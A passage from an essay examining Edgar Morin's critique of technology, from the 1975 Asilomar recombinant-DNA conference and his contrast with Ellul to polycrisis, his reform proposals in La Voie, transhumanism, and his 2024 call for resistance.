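Biologists had tried something of the kind seven years before. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and some feared that bacteria carrying the new combinations might spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments thought to be riskier. They required some experiments to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and they ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as the danger proved smaller than many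 had feared.

The French economist Latouche (1998), in *La société moderne face au défi technologique*, cites the failure of "the moratorium on biogenetics" as evidence that no ethical consideration holds technology back for long. If he means Berg's moratorium, this is harsh, since Berg's group asked for a pause until a conference could assess the risks, and researchers largely observed it. They also saw a possible limit before crossing it, which Morin thought nobody had done with the atomic bomb.

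So scientists are not always powerless, but their success at Asilomar depended on narrow conditions. There was no war, fairly few laboratories could do the work, and a government agency could withhold grants from those that broke its rules. The agency could not bind private companies in the same way, though many complied voluntarily. The organisers also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. In March 1975 the Soviet Union ratified the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly used genetic engineering to make disease agents more dangerous. The biologists' controls on accidents in their own work could not prevent such deliberate use by a state.

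In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the planned experiments at Harvard and asked a board of residents to examine them. The board heard experts on both sides for several months, then allowed the work with extra precautions. This was close to what Morin wanted, and it shows that the public can help judge specialised research when people have the time and authority to ask questions.

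### Where Morin and Ellul part

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had argued since the 1950s that technology is not neutral. In *The Technological Bluff* (1988), he rejects the comparison of technology to a knife, which can peel an apple or kill a neighbour, because technology has effects of its own however people use it. He argues that technical progress always involves sacrifice, raises more and greater problems than it solves, has harmful effects that are inseparable from its good ones, and has many effects that nobody foresaw.

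Morin would accept most of this, and his idea of ambivalence is almost identical to Ellul's claim about inseparable effects. Ellul went further in saying that the problems outgrow the solutions, though he admitted that nobody can measure the overall balance. Some of his examples are doubtful. He wrote that people live longer but lead diminished and fragile lives, whereas the World Health Organization estimates that healthy life expectancy worldwide rose from about 58 years in 2000 to more than 63 in 2019.

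The two men disagree about what drives the process. Ellul emphasizes "technique", by which he means all the rational and efficient methods people use in any field, including administration. He calls its growth "causal, not final", meaning that each advance leads to the next and nobody has chosen a destination. *In and Out of Control* describes his theory as one of self-augmenting and autonomous technique. *Beyond Ellul's Technique* (Roy, 2024) quotes his view that the state and technique "buttress and reinforce each other", but Ellul saw technique as the force that absorbs everything else, including people.

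Morin starts from scientific experiment and treats no part of the loop as dominant. In his 1978 talk, he warned against isolating technology and turning it into an idol, and he said that people who want to smash the idol also worship it. The warning fits Ellul, though Morin did not name him.

Ellul and Morin both used gunpowder as an example but drew different lessons from it. Ellul said the Chinese used it only for fireworks, but that its destructive potential was bound to be realized eventually. The Chinese in fact made gunpowder weapons centuries before Europeans did, which weakens his example, though not necessarily his point. Morin, following the historian Joseph Needham, was more interested in the societies that received the invention. He thought China's stable hierarchy had absorbed it without great upheaval, whereas European kings used cannon to destroy the castles of the feudal lords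 they were fighting. If Morin is right, a technology's effects depend partly on the conflicts already present in a society, which people can change.

The disagreement matters most for the question of what people can still do. In the foreword to his book, dated 1986, Ellul wrote that it was too late to change the course of technique and that humanity had missed a decisive opportunity. Morin later came closer to this view than was strictly consistent with his loop. In 1993 Morin and Kern wrote that technoscience had directed the world for a century and that its race was out of control. Yet they could still imagine a civilisation that governed its machines by human standards, with robots taking over the most narrowly specialised work. Latouche, who accepts much of Ellul's analysis, also refuses to call technology a destiny. Asilomar supports them against Ellul on one point, because the biologists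 there used state control of research, which had helped to build the bomb, to slow their own work.

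## How did the critique shape Morin's later writing on technology and risk?

In *La Voie* ("The Way"), a book of proposals for reform, Morin (2011) looked back on how his thinking had changed. He recalled that he first described humanity as living in a "planetary iron age" and in the prehistory of the human mind in the 1981 book, which he confirmed was retitled *Pour entrer dans le XXIe siècle* and given an added preface. He came to believe only in the 1990s that uncontrolled science, technology, economic activity and profit were carrying the world towards a chain of disasters. He had written about the threat of annihilation as early as 1982, so the new idea was that one disaster would lead to another.

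### Polycrisis

In 1993 Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern published *Terre-Patrie* ("Homeland Earth"), where they called technoscience blind and out of control. They introduced the word polycrisis for several crises that feed one another, so that nobody can solve one without dealing with the rest. They refused to rank the world's problems and thought the most urgent one was the way all the others depended on one another.

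The food crisis of 2007–08 is a later example. High oil prices raised the cost of fertiliser and transport and made biofuels more profitable, so farmers sold more maize to ethanol plants. As food prices rose, India and Vietnam restricted rice exports to protect their own people. This frightened importing countries into buying more, and the price of rice roughly tripled in about six months, although the harvest had not failed. Each government had a sensible reason to act, but their combined actions made the shortage worse.

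Crises can also happen at the same time without feeding one another, so anyone who uses the word "polycrisis" has to show how they are linked. In *La Voie*, Morin lists economic, ecological, demographic, urban, rural, political and religious crises, and mostly traces them to a common cause, globalisation, rather than to each other. He does describe one chain in which scarce resources encouraged speculation, which raised prices and pushed poor households in rich countries into debt. This debt, in his account, led to the financial crash of 2008. The chain omits most of what economists blame for the crash, above all reckless mortgage lending, and American house prices had begun to fall two years before oil prices peaked. Still, the economist James Hamilton argued in 2009 that high oil prices had helped to start the American recession, so part of Morin's account may be right.

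### A spaceship without a pilot

Morin (2019), in *Más allá de la globalización y del desarrollo, desesperanzas y esperanzas*, compared the Earth to a spaceship with no pilot, whose passengers are fighting among themselves. Its four engines are science, technology, industry and the economy. The text must be much older than its publication, probably from the winter of 2002–03, because he wrote that nobody could say whether there would be a war with Iraq within a month. He also thought globalisation had built the hardware of a world society, such as its communications, but not the software, meaning the part that thinks and organises.

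By 2011 profit had replaced industry as the fourth engine of Morin's spaceship. In June 2020 the foreign affairs committee of the French National Assembly questioned Morin by video about the lessons of Covid-19. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, en visioconférence, de M. Edgar Morin, philosophe et sociologue* (2020), the official record of the session, the deputy Hervé Berville asked why politics was not among the engines. Morin replied that there was a politics of globalisation, but it consisted of letting the economy dominate. His reply is more convincing than the image of the spaceship, because if governments chose to deregulate, they were steering all along, and other governments could choose differently.

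In *Vers l'abîme ?* ("Towards the abyss?"), a 2007 essay collection, Morin extended his older argument about by-products to the whole planet. He argued that progress itself had produced weapons of mass destruction and the damage to the biosphere, and he feared that they could wipe out humanity. The question mark in the title fits his view that decline is not inevitable.

Morin returned to the diagnosis in *La Voie*, this time treating economic development as ambivalent too. He credited it with new middle classes, freely chosen marriages and democratic hopes, but also blamed it for slums, loneliness and inequality. He cited a 2003 United Nations report that listed 54 countries as poorer than in 1990. By his account, life expectancy had fallen in 36 of them. These are real cases of regression, for which Morin rarely offered figures, but the figures are poor evidence that development was to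 blame. AIDS and the collapse of the Soviet Union explain many of the falls in life expectancy, and most of the countries have since made up the loss.

Morin also saw a danger in the end of the myth of progress. In the second half of the twentieth century, he wrote, the myth had spread across the planet as a promise of the best possible society in the West, a radiant future in the communist East and emancipation in the South. When these promises failed, people who had lost a secure future turned back to nation, ethnic group and religion. He repeated this explanation at the 2020 hearing, where he applied it mainly to the Arab world and conceded that religion had not returned to the same extent in Europe. Europe is a large exception, since the myth began there, and it suggests that losing faith in progress leads to a religious revival only where other conditions, such as failed states and stagnant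 economies, also encourage it.

### Metamorphosis

In the January newspaper article *Elogio de la metamorfosis*, Morin (2010) argued that a system that cannot deal with its vital problems will disintegrate unless it can produce a larger system that can. He called this change metamorphosis and thought it less likely than disintegration. His model was the caterpillar, which destroys and rebuilds itself inside the chrysalis and comes out as a butterfly while remaining the same creature. He preferred the word to "revolution" because a metamorphosis is just as radical but conserves life and cultural heritage. He hoped that nation states would become parts of a world society without disappearing.

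In the article he called the worsening crises a "negative" feedback loop. A negative loop dampens change, and the correct term for one that amplifies it is "positive", which he used in *La Voie*. He added there that such runaway loops break up physical systems but can transform human ones.

The comparison with the caterpillar is weak, because a caterpillar carries the genes for becoming a butterfly and a society has no such plan. Morin had a better precedent in the first cities and states, which grew out of small bands of hunter-gatherers who could not have imagined them. But that change took thousands of years and nobody intended it. By his account, it also brought war and slavery along with writing and philosophy. So it shows that societies can change deeply, but gives no reason to expect that they will do so in time, or that the result will solve the earlier problems.

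Morin thought the change would start small. He pointed out that Buddhism, Christianity, Islam, modern science and socialism all began with a few people at the margins. His list includes only movements that succeeded, and for each there must have been many that are now forgotten. He believed the next change had already begun in thousands of local initiatives whose participants did not know about one another and which no party or administration had counted. He wanted people to find, list and link these initiatives. In the acknowledgements of *La Voie*, he imagined a second volume that would do this as a permanently unfinished encyclopaedia. He wrote that the task was beyond his strength and left it to a committee.

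### Where would reform begin?

The reforms in *La Voie* range from the United Nations to funerals, and Morin insists that none can advance unless the others do. Political reform requires a reform of thought, which requires a reform of education, which requires political reform. He regards the reforms of thought and education as the master reforms because he blames schools for the habit of separating subjects. His remedies include "popular universities" where citizens could learn complex thought along with history, economics and ecology.

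An obvious objection is that a circle has no starting point. At the 2020 hearing, the deputy Jean-Louis Bourlanges said he agreed with Morin about values, but that people in public office found it very hard to know what to do, and he asked where to begin. Morin answered several other deputies at length but never returned to the question. He had seen the difficulty himself, since in an epigraph to *La Voie* he quotes André Gide's remark that improving people and improving their conditions depend on each other, so one does not know where to start.

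In the conclusion of the book, Morin describes the reforms as stimulating one another. This is a much weaker claim than saying that each reform strictly requires all the others, and it is more plausible, because under the stronger claim no reform could ever begin. On the weaker reading, reform can start anywhere, and a small success in one area makes the next a little easier. Morin's own example of capitalism, which grew up inside feudal society before breaking it apart, supports this reading.

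Morin also proposed a specific local institution, the "house of solidarity", which would bring charities together under one roof and keep volunteers and professionals on call for people in urgent distress. He wanted to try these houses out before extending them, so this proposal, at least, has an order of steps. It could also be tested, for instance by comparing how soon people in distress get help in similar towns with and without a house. Morin did not suggest this kind of measurement, perhaps because he so distrusted reducing life to numbers.

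For local democracy, he recommended participatory budgets, which let residents help decide how a city invests its money. He took the idea from Porto Alegre in Brazil, which introduced it in 1989. Of his proposals, this one has the best evidence behind it. The economist Sónia Gonçalves found in 2014 that Brazilian municipalities that adopted these budgets spent more on health and sanitation, and that infant mortality there fell. Yet Porto Alegre suspended its scheme in 2017, which fits Morin's warning at the end of *La Voie* that new ways decay unless people keep renewing them.

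He also wanted citizens' juries to question experts and elected officials about controversial projects. He acknowledged that women, immigrants, the young and the old may stay away, a party may pack the meetings, and the loudest speakers may take over. France tried something similar on a national scale, but the citizens had no power to see their conclusions carried out. In June 2020, three days before Morin's hearing, 150 citizens chosen by lot finished voting on proposals to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The following February, they gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their work.

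Some of the proposals are much less developed. Morin wanted to recruit judges, police officers, doctors and teachers partly for their moral qualities, and he asked who would judge the judges of ethics. His answer included a high council of people known for their own moral qualities, but this leaves open who would judge the council's members.

Morin called for a reformed United Nations with real powers to prevent wars, beginning with the removal of weapons of mass destruction, and to apply ecological and economic rules. Amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, each of which has nuclear weapons, and he does not explain why they would agree. By 2020 he was asking for less. He told the deputies that the UN was a disaster and suggested a "council of consciences", including Pope Francis, that might gain influence even without power.

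The objection therefore holds against the global proposals but not the local ones. This is awkward for Morin because the dangers that worried him most, nuclear war and damage to the biosphere, are global.

### Trust in the improbable

Morin filled the gap with hope, and gave five reasons for it in the 2010 article and again in *La Voie*. The first was that improbable things happen. Small Athens twice held off the Persian empire, and the Soviet army stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December 1941, days before the United States entered the war. He also believed that people have creative powers that lie dormant in settled times, that crises awaken these powers, that danger brings out what can save us, and that humanity has always longed for harmony. These last four are closer to a creed than to an argument, but he came to rely heavily on the first.

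At the 2020 hearing, Morin defined the probable as what a well-informed observer would expect from present trends, and said that it had rarely happened in history. He cited the First World War, the fall of the Soviet Union, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the coronavirus. The virus is a poor example, since public health experts had warned of a pandemic for years. Three of the four events were also disasters, so they are weak grounds for hope.

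A further problem is that Morin was hoping for a particular surprise, which can be unlikely even when some surprise is likely. Suppose that a hundred different surprises are possible in the next decade, each with a 2 per cent chance and none affecting the others. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, so historians of the decade will probably find something unexpected in it, even though each surprise had only a 2 per cent chance.

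Morin's memory of 1941 supports a more modest conclusion, that a small chance of success can be worth a great effort when failure would be catastrophic, and that the effort may raise the chance. He was twenty that year, and a lasting German domination of Europe looked probable, but it became less probable because people fought. Morin told the deputies that he was neither an optimist nor a pessimist but vigilant and determined, which is a sound attitude whether or not the improbable happens often.

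### Artificial intelligence and transhumanism

Morin wrote fairly little about artificial intelligence specifically. In "Computo ergo sum" ("I compute, therefore I am"), an essay in *Science avec conscience*, he argued that even a bacterium computes on its own behalf, to keep itself alive, while a computer does so for the people who use it. His argument concerned whose purposes a machine serves and set no limit on what machines might do. In the closing pages of *La Voie*, he listed supercomputers with intellectual qualities and autonomous machines among the possibilities of the future, along with colonies on a moon of Jupiter. By late 2026 such machines existed in the form of AI agents, which could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though generally in pursuit of goals that people had given them.

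Morin had more to say about transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome ageing and other human limits by technical means. In 2011 he took seriously the idea that implants, genetic changes and much longer lives might produce a "post-humanity", and he asked what would be worth keeping. He chose the ability to combine reason with passion, to understand other people and to love. He denied that post-humans could be immortal, because accidents, earthquakes, bacteria and viruses would still kill them. A calculation supports his point about accidents. If people never aged but had a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, they would live for 2,000 years on average, and fewer than one in a hundred would reach 10,000. Many transhumanists would be content with that, however, since they hope for much longer lives and do not promise immortality.

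The Covid-19 pandemic made Morin's criticism harsher. In an interview with *Le Monde* in April 2020, he said that transhumanism takes the myth of progress to its extreme, with its prediction that people will become immortal and control everything through artificial intelligence. Two months later, he told the deputies that the dream of mastering nature and abolishing death was a "false myth", because human beings are part of the nature they want to master.

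Morin's older worry was that people would adopt the logic of machines, which could happen even without intelligent machines. In *La Voie* he added that trying to rid humanity of all madness would turn people into robots.

Morin thought that technical change needed moral and social change to guide it. In *Homo sapiens à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle*, de Vulpian and Dupoux-Couturier (2019) use as an epigraph a sentence from his *Penser global* that makes this point and speaks of a biological, technical and computing "metamorphosis". Morin had used that word for the way out, but here it also covers a change that might go badly without guidance. In his January 2024 column for *Le Monde*, he wrote that authoritarian regimes were using computers to control populations and individuals, and were moving towards "societies of submission" that one could call neo-totalitarian. He did not mention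 artificial intelligence there.

### From reform to resistance

The same column is the darkest of these texts. Morin asked whether it was midnight in the century, borrowing the title of Victor Serge's 1939 novel. He thought the polycrisis was growing, with wars in Ukraine and Gaza and three rival empires. He now called scientific and technical progress the cause of the worst regressions of the age, citing the organisation of Auschwitz, the atomic bomb, ever deadlier wars and the ecological crisis.

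This goes further than ambivalence, and further than his examples support. In the first two cases, he wrote only that progress had made the outcome possible, not that it had caused it. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes and clubs, so slaughter on that scale does not require modern science. No war since 1945 has killed as many people as the Second World War, although a nuclear war could.

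In 2024 Morin also gave up, or nearly gave up, the central hope of *La Voie*. He wrote that one could imagine a change of course not long ago, but that it now seemed to be too late. He kept some of the caution of his 2011 foreword, which said that nobody ever knows if and when it is too late, and added that the unexpected was always possible. Instead of setting out reforms that might join up and transform the world, he now called for resistance, with or without hope, as in the first years of the German occupation. It would begin in the mind, with checking information, accepting uncertainty and refusing to hate a whole people. He also wanted associations to work together against hatred, and small communities to serve as "oases" that grow some of their own food and run part of their own economy. Most of these proposals were already in *La Voie*, but local communities there were meant to be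 the start of something larger, whereas in 2024 their first task was to hold out.
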